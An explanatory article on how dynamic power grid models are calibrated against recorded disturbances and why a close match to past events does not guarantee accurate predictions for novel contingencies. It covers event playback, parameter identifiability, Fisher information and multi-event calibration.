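# Calibrating power grid models to past disturbances and predicting new ones

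## How a grid model is checked against a recorded disturbance

Engineers use computer models to plan and run electricity grids. A dynamic model is a set of equations that simulates how voltages, frequency and power flows change in the seconds after a disturbance, such as a short circuit on a line or the loss of a power station. To check the model, engineers simulate a disturbance that instruments recorded on the real grid and compare the result with the recording. If the two differ, engineers calibrate the model by adjusting numbers in it until the simulation matches the recording.

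Suppose a large generator tripped (disconnected from the grid) last year, and the calibrated model now reproduces what followed almost exactly. Next year another generator trips on a windy night, with several new battery plants connected, and a transmission line fails at the same moment, a combination nobody has recorded before. How much does last year's match show about how well the model will predict this event? Operators need to know when they use the model to set limits on how much power a line may carry. Developers of AI controllers for the grid need to know too, because a proof that a controller is safe in the model may not hold on the real grid if the model is wrong.

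### Why operators simulate failures

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so generators have to supply, at every moment, about as much power as customers use and the lines lose. When a power station trips, the shortfall comes first from the kinetic energy of the heavy rotors still spinning in other power stations. The rotors slow down. Their speed sets the frequency of the alternating current, so frequency falls across the whole interconnected grid. To a first approximation,

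(2H / f₀) · df/dt = P_supply − P_demand

where f₀ is the normal frequency (60 hertz in North America) and both powers are fractions of the generating capacity online. H, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds for which the rotors' stored energy could supply full output. With H at 4 seconds, losing 2 per cent of supply makes frequency start to fall at 0.15 hertz per second.

Frequency indicates whether the grid as a whole has too much or too little power. Voltage is more local. It depends heavily on reactive power, which flows back and forth in each cycle to sustain electric and magnetic fields and does no net work. Reactive power is hard to transmit over long distances, so a short circuit can lower voltage in one region while barely changing frequency.

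Operators plan for the grid to survive contingencies, the loss or failure of equipment such as a line or a generator, without cutting off customers. Silverstein, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Model Validation Using Phasor Measurement Unit Data*, explain that engineers use models in place of tests because nobody could test every combination of conditions a grid may meet. Utilities do stage some modest disturbances. The Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the transmission network in the US Northwest, regularly switches in a 1,400-megawatt braking resistor to make the western grid oscillate. In May 2001, western engineers deliberately dropped generation at the Grand Coulee and Hoover dams to see how other plants would respond, according to *Power System Model Validation* (2010) by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's reliability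 standards. No operator would stage a failure that might black out several states, so operators have to study such failures in simulation first.

### What a dynamic model contains

Many grid models share one mathematical form:

dx/dt = f(x, y, θ)

0 = g(x, y, θ)

Here x holds the quantities that take time to change, such as rotor speeds and the internal states of controllers. The quantities in y, mainly network voltages and currents, adjust instantly in the model. The parameters θ include gains and time constants.

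In a model of a conventional power station, one group of equations represents the generator's rotor and magnetic fields. Another represents the exciter and voltage regulator, which adjust the rotor's field to hold voltage near a target, often with a stabiliser that damps oscillations. A third represents the governor, which opens or closes the turbine's valves when frequency drifts. For an inverter-based resource (a solar, wind or battery plant connected through power electronics), the equations mostly represent control software. The model should also include the protective relays and software that disconnect equipment when voltage, frequency or current leaves its permitted range, since disconnection abruptly changes an otherwise smooth response.

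Customers' demand, or load, is the least certain part of the model. Engineers have traditionally represented it as a mixture of constant impedance, constant current and constant power. By 2010, NERC was reporting that such static models looked inadequate as air conditioning and power electronics spread. According to NERC's *Power Plant Model Verification and Testing for Synchronous Machines* (2018), a typical planning study simulates 30 to 60 seconds of grid behavior, advancing all these equations in steps of about 4 milliseconds.

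A model's parameters and its structure can both be wrong. Parameters are values that engineers can change without changing the equations, while the structure is the equations, including their control modes, limits and protections. When western utilities sent staff to inspect power stations after two large outages in 1996, they found modern exciters modelled with equations for an older rotating type, and stabilisers that were included in the model but out of service.

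Some model errors are structural, meaning that no choice of parameter values can correct them. After certain short circuits in Florida and southern California, voltage stayed low for seconds because the motors in home air conditioners had stalled. In simulations with the three-phase motor models then in use, voltage recovered at once. Utility engineers reproduced the delay only by adding a second state to the load model, in which a motor becomes a fixed impedance once voltage falls below roughly 60 per cent. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, makes the same distinction for models of plants that trip, where the parameter values may be inaccurate or the model may not represent the behaviour at all.

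### Phasor models and EMT models

Structure also includes how much detail a model uses to represent the alternating current. A phasor model represents only the slowly changing size and angle of the voltage wave, and treats the network as settling instantly after any change. An electromagnetic transient (EMT) model simulates the wave itself, with differential equations for the network as well as for the machines. Phasor models lose little accuracy for grids of large rotating generators, because the oscillations that threaten such grids are usually slower than a few hertz.

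Power electronics act much faster. In *Limitations of RMS-based Stability Assessment of Converter-based Grids*, Jane-Soneira, Stanojev and colleagues (2026) modelled a small industrial grid with one wind turbine using both phasor analysis and EMT simulation. The phasor analysis gave four eigenvalues, whose real parts show whether a small disturbance grows or dies away, and all four indicated stability. In the EMT simulation, the voltage oscillated at about 3.4 kilohertz with growing amplitude. Neither result was checked against a field recording. The models disagreed because the turbine's controls were interacting with electrical dynamics that the phasor model had removed by assumption, so retuning the phasor model's parameters could not have revealed the problem. Many system operators still rely on phasor models because EMT simulation of a large grid takes so much computing, as *Comparative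 Assessment of Frequency Scans using EMT and RMS Models* (2026) notes.

### Event playback

Most checks of a single plant use event playback, and most of the data come from phasor measurement units (PMUs). A PMU records voltage, current and frequency at least 30 times a second and stamps each measurement with satellite time. Ordinary control-room telemetry reports only every two to four seconds, so it misses most of what happens in a disturbance. Even at 60 samples a second, however, a PMU recording cannot show an oscillation faster than 30 hertz, so neither the data nor the phasor model would show the 3.4-kilohertz instability.

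*A Testbed and Methods for Improved Power Plant Model Validation* (Eisenbarth, 2020) describes the procedure. The engineer starts with a model of the whole grid, finds the point where the PMU sits, and keeps only the plant's side of that point. An artificial voltage source replaces the deleted grid. The engineer then sets the plant to its condition just before the event, including its power output and which controls were switched on. During the simulation, the source reproduces the recorded voltage and frequency moment by moment, and the software calculates the active power (the kind that does work) and reactive power that the plant model delivers in response. The engineer plots the two calculated curves over the recorded ones.

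If they differ too much, calibration begins. Wang, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced Model Validation and Calibration using Synchrophasors*, describe the usual procedure: software picks out the parameters to which the simulated output is most sensitive, then searches for values that bring the curves together. A common measure of the mismatch is the sum of squared errors,

J(θ) = Σ [P_sim(t, θ) − P_rec(t)]² + [Q_sim(t, θ) − Q_rec(t)]²

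where P and Q are active and reactive power and the sum runs over all the recorded instants. The search keeps each parameter between an upper and a lower limit, though several different sets of values may fit almost equally well. Practice has not moved far from this. *Causal Discovery for Resiliency-Prioritized Transmission Expansion Planning in Power Systems* (2026) also corrects mismatches by adjusting uncertain control parameters within the manufacturers' ranges. NERC advises against leaving the job to numerical curve fitting without engineering judgement.

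Sometimes the engineer has to question the model's structure instead. An 80-megawatt solar plant in New England failed to ride through a nearby fault in which several lines tripped, and its output dropped to 20 megawatts and took about 50 seconds to recover. The region's grid operator, ISO-NE (2023), played the recorded voltage through the plant's original model and then through a version with hypothetical controls.

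A model can reproduce a recorded disturbance very closely. In *STATCOM Performance Evaluation Using Operation Data from Digital Fault Recorder*, Yang, Chou and colleagues (2019) tested the manufacturer's EMT model of a STATCOM, a power-electronic device that steadies voltage by supplying or absorbing reactive power. They compared the model's output with data from a fault recorder that takes 9,600 samples a second. In a March 2018 fault, the device's reactive output peaked at 153.5 megavars and the simulated output at 154.8. In another fault eight days later, the peaks were 144.3 and 143.8.

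Many models fail the playback test. Silverstein and colleagues report that, in Bonneville's experience, 60 to 70 per cent of the models that generator owners had developed did not accurately predict what PMUs recorded at the plant.

### Why playback tests less than a simulation of the whole grid

On a real grid, a plant's current and the voltage around it affect each other, so the recorded voltage already contains the grid's response, including its response to the plant. In playback, the artificial source follows the recording regardless of what the plant model does. Yang and colleagues compare this source to an "infinite bus", a supply so strong that nothing connected to it can shift its voltage.

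Their STATCOM measures the strength of the surrounding grid by injecting reactive power and detecting how far the voltage moves, then sets its gain accordingly. This wouldn't work against a rigid source, because the source's voltage doesn't respond to the injection. The engineers therefore had to estimate the grid's strength separately, let the simulated device adjust itself to that estimate for ten seconds, and remove the estimate before the recording began.

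A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Let d be the voltage deviation that a disturbance would cause if the plant did not react, and v the deviation that actually occurs. The plant responds with a current i = Gv, and the grid turns that current into a further voltage change Zi. Then v = d + ZGv, which gives

v = d / (1 − ZG)

Suppose ZG is 0.9, so that v is ten times d. A model in which G is 5 per cent too large passes playback, because v is taken from the recording and the simulated current is off by only 5 per cent. In a simulation of the whole grid, where v is calculated, ZG becomes 0.945 and v is about eighteen times d, or about 80 per cent too high. Real plants respond over time and differently at each frequency, but the same feedback determines whether an oscillation dies out or grows.

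Simulating the whole grid is harder and takes far more work, because the model has to calculate every voltage itself and engineers first have to reconstruct the state of the grid just before the event. They need to know which lines were in service, what each generator was producing, how transformers were set and what customers were using. For the western blackout of August 1996 this took nearly a year, and NERC reports that it took another six months of modelling before the simulation matched the recordings well. North American standards set separate requirements for the two tests. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that owners of large generators had to verify their plant models every ten years, and planning authorities had to compare the system model with a real disturbance at least every two. The federal regulator approved revised versions of these standards in February 2026, according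 to Texas RE's *IBR Standards Under FERC Order 901* (2026).

### Reproducing an event and predicting one

Calibration adjusts parameters until a simulation matches recorded data. Validation is the judgement that a model is accurate enough for a stated use. Everyday usage is looser. Eisenbarth observes that when companies share plant models, they label each one validated or not validated, with no indication of how uncertain any parameter is. Passing playback supports a narrower claim than the label suggests, namely that the model's output came close to the recorded output for one starting condition and one recording of voltage and frequency. If engineers tuned the model on the same event, the tuning accounts for part of the agreement.

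The August 1996 blackout shows how reproducing a known event differs from predicting an unknown one. In the model used at the time, the power flow between Oregon and California settled down after the disturbance, but the real flow swung more and more widely until the western grid broke apart. Later, with the recordings available, engineers reproduced the event, but only after they removed the frequency response of many thermal power stations from the model, added motors to the load and modeled the controls on a major direct-current line in detail.

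NERC warns that a system model tuned to match an event may not apply once conditions change. It also points out that engineers cannot check a planning model directly against measurements, because the model describes a grid some years in the future. They can check only the parts that represent existing equipment. A fairer test of prediction is to leave a recorded disturbance, called a held-out event, out of the calibration and simulate it afterwards.

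### Three kinds of novelty

A novel contingency is a disturbance that involves operating conditions, equipment or a combination of failures not found in the record used to check the model. The generator trip imagined for next year is novel in all three ways, and each is a different reason to doubt the model.

Equipment can behave differently under new operating conditions. In the model of the Virginia STATCOM, the gain was about 23 on a strong grid and about 14 on a weaker one, so the STATCOM would respond differently to the same voltage dip. Recordings made only while the grid was strong don't test the model at the lower gain.

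The record may contain no relevant behaviour for new equipment, or for old equipment with new software. Load can be new too. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) reports that in 2026 data centres shed 3 gigawatts of demand within seconds on the PJM grid, which serves much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. A load model fitted to disturbances from before such centres were common provides no evidence about when they disconnect.

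Several failures at once can put well-known machines into conditions that single failures seldom cause. In June 2004, several protective relays failed in the western grid. A fault that relays would normally clear in a fraction of a second lasted more than 30 seconds, and three nuclear units at Palo Verde in Arizona tripped. Later simulations reproduced the frequency and the flows on the main lines reasonably well, but they overstated the reactive power from the Palo Verde generators by nearly 50 per cent while voltage was low. NERC traces this error to how the simulation programs treated magnetic saturation in the machines.

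## Why a good match does not settle the parameters

A calibrated model can mispredict a new disturbance even when its equations are right, because quite different parameter values can reproduce the same recording. The search for the best fit returns one set of values without showing whether it is the right one. A small model of grid frequency illustrates how this happens and why nobody may notice the error until an unusually large disturbance.

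### Two models that fit the same event

After a power station trips, frequency eventually settles at a lower value. Governors raise the output of the other stations in proportion to the drop, and load shrinks a little, because many motors use less power when they turn more slowly. Let G be the strength of the governor response, D the strength of the load response and P the lost generation. All three are per-unit values, which means that power is a fraction of the grid's rated power and frequency a fraction of its normal value. Frequency settles when the two responses together make up the loss, so the settled drop is

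Δf = P / (G + D)

In an invented example, two models of a 50-hertz grid have different parameters. Model A has G = 20 and D = 1, and model B has G = 18 and D = 3. G + D is 21 in both, so a loss of 0.03 lowers frequency by 0.03/21 of 50 hertz, or 0.071 hertz, in either model.

Now suppose the power stations can raise their output by at most 0.07, and the grid loses 0.08. In model A, the governors would have to supply 20/21 of the loss, or 0.076, which is above their limit. They stop at 0.07, and the load response has to cover the remaining 0.01. With D = 1, that takes a frequency drop of 0.01, or half a hertz. In model B, the governors need to supply only 0.069, which is just within their limit.

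| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Governor response G | 20 | 18 |
| Load response D | 1 | 3 |
| Frequency drop after losing 0.03 | 0.071 Hz | 0.071 Hz |
| Governor output after losing 0.03 | 0.0286 | 0.0257 |
| Governor output after losing 0.08 | 0.070 (at the limit) | 0.0686 |
| Settled frequency after losing 0.08 | 49.50 Hz | 49.81 Hz |

The two models predict the same settled frequency for every loss up to 0.0735, the size at which model A's governors reach their limit. An operator could record hundreds of ordinary trips, fit either model to the settled frequencies, and have no reason to prefer one over the other.

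The example leaves out how frequency reaches its settled value. On a real grid, frequency usually dips below that value before recovering, by an amount that depends on inertia and on how fast the governors act. In model A the dip might be deep enough for relays to start disconnecting customers (load shedding), which would change where frequency settles. A recording of the whole path would also help distinguish the models, since load responds almost at once and governors take seconds. The most direct check is to measure how much extra power the stations delivered. On a 30-gigawatt grid, a loss of 0.03 is 900 megawatts, of which the governors would replace 857 megawatts in model A and 771 in model B.

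### The sensitivity matrix

Least-squares calibration minimises the squared mismatch J(θ). To find the parameter changes that leave J almost unaltered, start at the best fit θ* and change the parameters by a small amount δ. The simulated output then changes by about Aδ, where A is the sensitivity matrix. Wang, Menon and colleagues (2019), in *A Generic and Robust Model Validation & Calibration Software*, write this matrix out for event playback. Each column belongs to one parameter θⱼ. It lists the derivatives of active power, ∂P(tᵢ)/∂θⱼ, at all the recorded instants, followed by the derivatives of reactive power, ∂Q(tᵢ)/∂θⱼ. If the fit is close and δ is small,

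J(θ* + δ) ≈ J(θ*) + ‖Aδ‖²

so the match gets worse only to the extent that Aδ differs from zero. Wang and colleagues give two reasons why it may not. A column may have very small entries, in which case the parameter hardly affects the output during this event and could take almost any value. Or several columns may be nearly linearly dependent. If two columns are almost parallel, for instance, an engineer can raise one parameter and lower the other, and the two changes in the output cancel.

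The frequency example has both faults. The derivatives of the settled drop with respect to G and D are both −P/(G + D)², so their columns are identical, and G and D affect the fit only through their sum. The column for the limit on governor output is all zeros because a loss of 0.03 doesn't bring the governors near that limit, so a limit of 0.05 or 0.5 would fit equally well.

Columns of zeros are a particular problem for behaviour that appears only in severe events. *Diffusion Model-based Parameter Estimation in Dynamic Power Systems* (2024) used a machine-learning method to estimate 30 parameters to which simulated faults were relatively sensitive. The method could not identify the resistance and reactance of stalled motors from an ordinary fault, because they had a negligible effect on the response to it. Stalled motors caused the slow voltage recovery in Florida and southern California.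 An engineer could therefore fit a load model closely to ordinary faults and still have no evidence about the values that matter most when motors stall.

### Fisher information and the Cramér–Rao bound

How small a change in the output has to be before it escapes notice depends on measurement noise. If every measurement has an independent random error with standard deviation σ, the Fisher information matrix is

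F = AᵀA / σ²

It expresses how quickly the match deteriorates as the parameters move away from the best fit, in units of the noise. The Cramér–Rao bound converts this into a limit on accuracy:

variance of the estimate of θₖ ≥ (F⁻¹)ₖₖ

If a fitting method is right on average, its estimates have a standard deviation of at least 1/√λ along a direction in which F has eigenvalue λ, however good its search algorithm. Taking four times as many samples of the same response would halve this minimum. But if two columns of A are identical, F has a zero eigenvalue, and more such samples don't help.

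Virginillo, Derviškadić and Paolone (2025), in *Identification of Power System Dynamic Model Parameters using the Fisher Information Matrix*, applied this to a generator's controls to decide in advance whether to fit the generator's speed or its electrical power. They simulated a standard test grid with nine buses (connection points), switched on a 15-megawatt load, and added artificial noise to produce 100 sets of measurements. From each set they estimated five parameters with a least-squares search: the gain of the voltage regulator and four parameters of the governor and turbine. By the Fisher information matrix, power was the better choice, and the estimates from power did scatter less, with an average variance of 0.0028 against 0.0068 from speed. The exception was the voltage regulator's gain, whose variance was about nine times larger when they fitted power.

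Their results also appear to contain nearly dependent columns. When they fitted speed, their average estimates of the turbine gain and two droop coefficients, which set how strongly the governor reacts to a change in speed, were all about 2.1 per cent too high. All three estimates scattered by about 1.2 per cent from run to run. A likely reason is that the turbine's response depends mostly on the ratio of its gain to the droop coefficients, so raising all three by the same percentage barely changes the simulated curve. The search started with the gain 1.9 per cent too high and left it near that value. The droop coefficients started about 6 per cent too low and 7 per cent too high, and the search moved them until their percentage errors matched that of the gain. The Cramér–Rao bound does not reveal such a shared error, because it applies to estimates that are right on average.

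The bound also predicted the actual scatter poorly. When Virginillo and colleagues estimated one parameter at a time, Fisher information correctly ranked the five parameters from least to most uncertain, but the variance of the best-determined one was roughly 700,000 times its calculated bound. The method is more useful for choosing between measurements than for stating how accurate a calibrated parameter is. It also assumes the model's equations are correct, so it cannot reveal a structural error.

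### Sloppy directions in generator models

Researchers call a model sloppy when the eigenvalues of its Fisher information matrix spread over many orders of magnitude. A few combinations of parameters strongly affect the output, while others can change a lot and barely affect it. In *Comparing analytic and data-driven approaches to parameter identifiability*, Evangelou, Stankovic and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in a textbook model of one generator connected to an infinite bus.

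They distinguish two kinds of unidentifiability. A model is structurally unidentifiable if different parameter values give exactly the same output even without noise, as different pairs of G and D can when settled frequency is the only measurement. It is practically unidentifiable if the outputs differ but noise leaves the parameters unreasonably uncertain. Another measurement can solve the structural problem without solving the practical one. Suppose the operator in the frequency example also measures governor output, with an error of 1 per cent. If model A is correct, the error in D is about 0.2, a fifth of its value. The predicted settled frequency after a loss of 0.08 could still be anywhere from 49.38 to 49.58 hertz.

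The generator model has 11 adjustable parameters. Evangelou and colleagues assumed that instruments recorded all six of its changing quantities from 3 to 5 seconds after a disturbance. The eigenvalues spanned about 11 orders of magnitude, and about six parameters were identifiable at a cut-off that corresponds to errors of a few per cent. When they removed the other five parameters, the simplified model still reproduced four of the six quantities to within a few per cent on average, with errors of up to about 10 per cent in the other two. They also simulated 10,000 recordings with the parameters varied by up to 10 per cent, and trained a machine-learning method to estimate the parameters from them. It recovered the six identifiable parameters with average errors of less than 1 per cent of their range, but its estimates of the other five were no more accurate than using the middle of the range.

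The two least identifiable parameters were damping and inertia, which is surprising because they govern the rotor's swings, the most studied motion of the machine. *Why the Swing Parameters Are Sloppy* (Kumar, Parimi and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the timing of the recording. In this model the rotor swings about 2.5 times a second and the swings die out within roughly a second, while the machine's magnetic fields take longer to settle. By the third second the swing has shrunk to about three millionths of its original size. The paper compares the rotor to a weight held by a spring inside a heavy, slowly sliding sled. Once the weight stops bouncing, it rides along with the sled, and its mass no longer affects what an observer sees. The swing does leave a small lasting shift in the magnetic fields, but changes in other parameters can reproduce more than 99.6 per cent of that shift.

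Kumar and colleagues calculate that, with noise typical of PMUs, the first two seconds determine nine of the 11 parameters, and inertia most precisely, to about 0.1 per cent. The period from 3 to 5 seconds determines only five, and inertia is not among them, even with a larger initial swing or a change of load. The first two seconds determine damping only if the initial swing is larger and the frequency measurement is very accurate. These counts are upper limits because they assume measurements of voltages inside the machine, which PMUs cannot take.

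Playback recordings normally include the early seconds. Quint (2016), in *Power Plant Model Verification using PMUs*, recommends at least 10 seconds of data from before the disturbance and 30 from after it. The poor result for inertia therefore comes from choosing a late window, and most engineers calibrating a generator of this kind would not encounter it. But a recording still determines some parameters well and others hardly at all, and engineers can't tell which from the quality of the match.

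### When a poorly determined parameter matters

A poorly determined parameter does not always spoil a prediction. Let z be the quantity that an engineer wants to predict and c the list of its derivatives with respect to the parameters. The variance of the prediction is then about

var(z) ≈ cᵀ F⁻¹ c

If z depends only on combinations of parameters that the recording determines well, this variance stays small even if individual parameters are far from their true values. This is the best argument for calibrated models with many uncertain parameters, and it is a good argument when the new disturbance resembles the recorded one. In the frequency example, the prediction for any loss up to 0.0735 depends only on G + D, which the recorded event determines.

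Once the governors reach their limit, the settled drop becomes (P − 0.07)/D, which depends on D but not on G. Different values of D fit the recorded event equally well if G changes to compensate, so the formula gives an infinite variance. Inertia is a similar case for the generator recorded from 3 to 5 seconds, because it hardly affects that part of the recording. But the initial rate at which frequency falls after a new loss is inversely proportional to inertia, so a 20 per cent error in inertia produces an error of about that size in the predicted rate. A calibrated model is therefore most likely to predict badly when the response to a new disturbance depends on combinations of parameters that the old one didn't test. Limits and protections often cause this, because they have no effect until an event is large enough to reach them.

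### The 2016 calibration exercise

In October 2016 the North American SynchroPhasor Initiative (NASPI), an industry group for users of PMUs, and NERC gave several teams the same calibration problem. The exercise was part of NASPI's *Model Verification Tools Technical Workshop* (2016) in Seattle. *NASPI-NERC Workshop PPMV Tools Calibration Session Overview* (Quint and Ramasubramanian, 2016) describes the design. The organisers supplied models of three generators, driven by steam, gas and water, and knew that all three models had errors. For each generator the teams received PMU data for twelve disturbances, some of which might involve different operating modes. The teams adjusted the models to fit the data and returned them, and the organisers then tested them on another dataset.

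The data probably came at least partly from simulation. Gitstar Ranking's *Simscape Electrical Power Plant Model Validation*, a listing for a code example that uses the workshop's steam and gas plants, describes the plants as stylised and not representative of actual equipment. Stylised plants were an advantage for testing calibration, because organisers can check calibrated parameters only if they know the true values, and nobody knows all of those for a real power station.

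The workshop judged models visually. *Disturbance-Based PPMV Overview* (Quint, 2016) describes a good model as one that approximates the general shape of the response very well, with only minor differences between events. The tools could do very well by that standard. *Calibration of Stability Model Parameters using EnKF* (Diao, 2016) reports results for the hydroelectric generator from a team at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that used a statistical method called an ensemble Kalman filter. Calibration reduced the typical error in reactive power over the twelve events from between 2.5 and 17.8 megavars to between 0.13 and 1.14. Errors in active power, which had reached 1.61 megawatts, fell to 0.24 or less.

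In *NASPI-NERC Workshop PPMV Tools Calibration Session Simulations*, Quint and Ramasubramanian (2016) then compared four teams' work on the steam generator. The teams were the Pacific Northwest team and others from Georgia Tech, the software company MathWorks and the consultancy Electric Power Group. Quint and Ramasubramanian concluded that a team could get a good match without getting the parameters right. Twelve events for one generator is more data than many plant owners have, so a lack of recordings is unlikely to explain this. Later analyses of the same data examined how well values tuned on one event fitted the others.

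The industry now has separate names for the two kinds of accuracy, "mean response error" and "mean parameter error", both listed in Wang and colleagues' 2024 report on calibration. An engineer with a real plant can calculate only the response error, because calculating the parameter error requires knowing the true parameter values.

### Judgement, bounds and tuning fewer parameters

In March 2016, before the workshop, NERC's Quint warned PMU users that "a matching response does not mean a verified model" and cautioned them against numerical curve fitting. He recommended that they first run example playbacks to learn which parameters affect the output, and that they consider whether a failed controller might explain a very poor match.

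Many engineers would reply that competent practice already follows this advice. In *Generator Parameter Validation & Calibration Tool*, Nayak and Chen (2016) describe how Electric Power Group's software tuned only the 15 most sensitive of each generator's 60 to 70 parameters. It kept inertia and time constants within tight bounds and allowed gains to vary more. The engineers ran the search several times, narrowing the bounds as they went, and used a few events for tuning and all of them for checking. Quint and Ramasubramanian found that small changes to a few sensitive parameters could bring most of the improvement. They also reported that the calibrated model of a large thermal plant later passed checks against dozens of events.

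These habits help, but the Electric Power Group team still listed non-unique results among its main findings. Its bounds on gains were also wide enough that the search could compensate for errors elsewhere in the model. In one example, a stabiliser gain went from 10 to 50.

Engineering judgement has a precise place in the mathematics. Attia, Maldonado and colleagues (2023), in *Centralized calibration of power system dynamic models using variational data assimilation*, calibrate load models by minimising a sum of two terms. In simplified form,

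J(θ) = ½ Σ (mismatch / σ)² + ½ Σ ((θₖ − θₖ⁰) / sₖ)²

where θₖ⁰ is the engineer's estimate of a parameter before seeing the recording and sₖ is how far off that estimate might be. The added term keeps every parameter from drifting, even where the recording has no effect. In those directions, however, the calibrated value is simply the engineer's original estimate. If that estimate came from a factory test or an inspection, the result may be very good, but the match with the recording is no evidence for it. Attia and colleagues themselves warn that informative data on loads are so scarce that overfitting is "a real danger".

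Bounds have a similar effect. Suppose experience with other grids puts the load response D between 0.5 and 1.5, and the recorded event fixes G + D at 21. The bounds rule out model B but still allow a settled frequency between 49.00 and 49.67 hertz after the loss of 0.08, because the prediction is very sensitive to D once the governors are at their limit. Reporting that range would be more honest than picking one value from it.

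Tuning fewer parameters can hide an error, because the tuned parameters compensate for wrong values in the fixed ones. If an engineer fixes D at 1 and tunes only G, the search returns G = 20 and a perfect match, even if model B is the true one. Albustami, Taha and Mahadevan measured this effect in *DAE-Aware Bayesian Inference for Joint Generator-Network Parameter Estimation* (2026), using a simulated grid with nine buses and 21 unknown parameters: the inertia and damping of three generators, and the resistance and reactance of the lines and transformers. Many combinations of these gave nearly the same response. When the researchers held the network's values at slightly wrong figures and tuned only the generators, one damping value was wrong by 12.2 per cent and the inertia values by an average of 9.6 per cent. When they estimated everything together, those errors were 0.4 and 0.7 per cent.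 They warn that a model tuned with the network's values fixed might fit past events but fail when the network's layout or loading changes.

Estimating everything together does not fully solve the problem either. Albustami and colleagues tried it briefly on a 39-bus grid with 108 unknown parameters. The simulated curves matched closely, and the average errors were between 2 and 5 per cent. But only 14 of the 108 true values fell within the ranges meant to contain them 95 per cent of the time, which the researchers attributed to limited tuning of the method. Both tests were also easier than real calibration because they used the same equations to generate the data and to fit them.

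Fixing parameters therefore reduces scatter but risks more bias. This is worthwhile if the fixed values are accurate, which has to be checked independently, as do the model's equations. Quint and Ramasubramanian say that anyone who calibrates from disturbances must first know that the model's structure is correct, since tuning can otherwise hide a structural error. They also strongly prefer measurements at the generator's own terminals, including field winding measurements. These add rows to the sensitivity matrix and can separate parameters whose effects look alike from outside the plant. In their own exercise, however, the PMU was on the grid side of the transformer.

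## What calibrating on many events adds

Engineers guard against overfitting mainly by calibrating one set of parameters on several disturbances and then testing it on others. Errors in two parameters that cancel out in one event may not cancel out in another. The method works if the events differ in ways that expose such errors, but recordings that look quite different may all fit the same wrong values.

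### When a second event helps

With K events, simultaneous calibration minimises the total mismatch J₁(θ) + … + J_K(θ). If the measurement errors are independent, the Fisher information matrices add up:

F = F₁ + F₂ + … + F_K

Adding an event can therefore lower the Cramér–Rao bound on an estimate's variance but never raise it. Wang and colleagues make a similar argument for using many events in their 2024 report for NASPI. However, F still has a zero eigenvalue if some change in the parameters has no effect on the output of any event.

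In the frequency example, every ordinary trip determines the same sum, G + D, so a second one reveals nothing about how that sum divides. Once a loss takes the governors to their limit, L, the settled drop is (P − L)/D, and two such losses of different sizes give

D = (P₁ − P₂) / (Δf₁ − Δf₂)

and L and G follow. Two large trips and one ordinary one therefore determine what hundreds of ordinary trips cannot. But if model A is the true one, losses of 0.08 and 0.09 lower frequency by half a hertz and a full hertz. Operators work hard to prevent such events, so these recordings seldom exist.

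*A Hybrid Systems Approach to Parameterizing the PERC1 Model for Data Centers* (Odunlami and Netto, 2026) gives a more practical example, using a standard model of how data centres disconnect from the grid and reconnect. In PERC1, part of the load disconnects once voltage has stayed below a threshold for a set delay. A recording shows when the load disconnected, but different pairs of threshold and delay can produce the same time, because voltage reaches a lower threshold later and a shorter delay can offset this.

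Odunlami and Netto simulated a nearby fault that cut voltage to 0.45 of normal. The true threshold was 0.70 and the delay was 50 milliseconds. Starting from the vendor's default threshold of 0.5, the search returned 0.52 and 17 milliseconds, which matched the recording as well as the true values did. They then added a second disturbance, in which voltage fell more slowly, to 0.60. Calibrating on both events gave estimates of 0.694 and 47 milliseconds.

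The model fitted to the first event alone would have wrongly kept the whole data centre connected during the second, because voltage never fell below 0.52. With the true settings, 60 per cent of the load disconnected.

PERC1 also has two delays, one for detecting a dip and one for acting on it. Odunlami and Netto prove that recordings determine only the sum of these delays, however many dips are recorded, unless a second dip arrives while the load is still returning from the first. Knowing only the sum doesn't affect predictions for another isolated dip, but it could matter when a line fails, reconnects and fails again.

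### Calibrating on events together or in turn

Simultaneous calibration can be slow. According to the 2024 report, one playback typically takes half a second to a second, and calculating the sensitivities of 30 parameters for one event takes about half a minute. With ten events, each new sensitivity matrix the search needs takes around five minutes. Recordings also arrive over months or years, and engineers would rather not repeat the whole calculation for each new one.

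Sequential calibration takes the events in turn. For each event, the search starts from the previous estimate θ̂ and pays a penalty for moving away from it. In simplified form, it minimises

J_k(θ)/σ² + λ (θ − θ̂)ᵀ F (θ − θ̂)

where F is the information from the earlier events. The penalty is large for combinations of parameters that those events determined well and small for the others. The weight λ controls how much the earlier events count. If the model's output depended linearly on its parameters, λ = 1 would give the same answer as fitting all the events together. Grid models are not linear, so the order matters, and an unlucky first event can leave the search stuck at a poor solution. The remedy in the 2024 report is to try several orders, test every resulting set of parameters against all the events, and keep the best.

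The report also describes software for deciding which recordings to use, which measures features of each recording, such as its peak, settling time and damping, and compares them with earlier events. It favours events that excite strong and varied responses or look unlike the existing ones. This avoids filling the library with near-copies, but recordings can look different and still contain the same information. In the frequency example, losses of 0.01 and 0.07 produce very different drops, yet both determine only the sum G + D, not G and D separately.

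### The gas plant from the 2016 exercise

In 2019 a GE-led team, Wang, Menon and colleagues, published an analysis of data from the 2016 calibration exercise. They first tuned a generator's parameters on one event at a time, but the resulting values did not fit the other events well. For the gas plant, they then tried two kinds of sequential calibration. One penalised departures from earlier estimates, with a forgetting factor of 0.01, and the other started each search where the last one had ended.

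Because the exercise used models with known errors, the team could compare the results with the true parameters. The table below shows root-mean-square errors, in units the team did not state. The averages are calculated here from the team's figures for the twelve events.

| | True parameters | Faulty defaults | Sequential, with penalty | Sequential, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active power, average | 2.27 | 2.93 | 2.40 | 2.17 |
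| Active power, event 5 | 4.15 | 3.10 | 3.81 | 3.72 |
| Active power, event 7 | 20.49 | 14.68 | 19.39 | 19.25 |
| Reactive power, average | 0.2 | 801 | 29.9 | 1.8 |
| Reactive power, event 9 | 0.43 | 2,613 | 304 | 6.79 |

The slide labels active power before reactive power, so its first block of figures is presumably for active power. If so, sequential calibration greatly reduced the reactive-power error on every event. It reduced the active-power error on ten events but increased it on events 5 and 7, where the true parameters fitted active power worse than the faulty defaults did.

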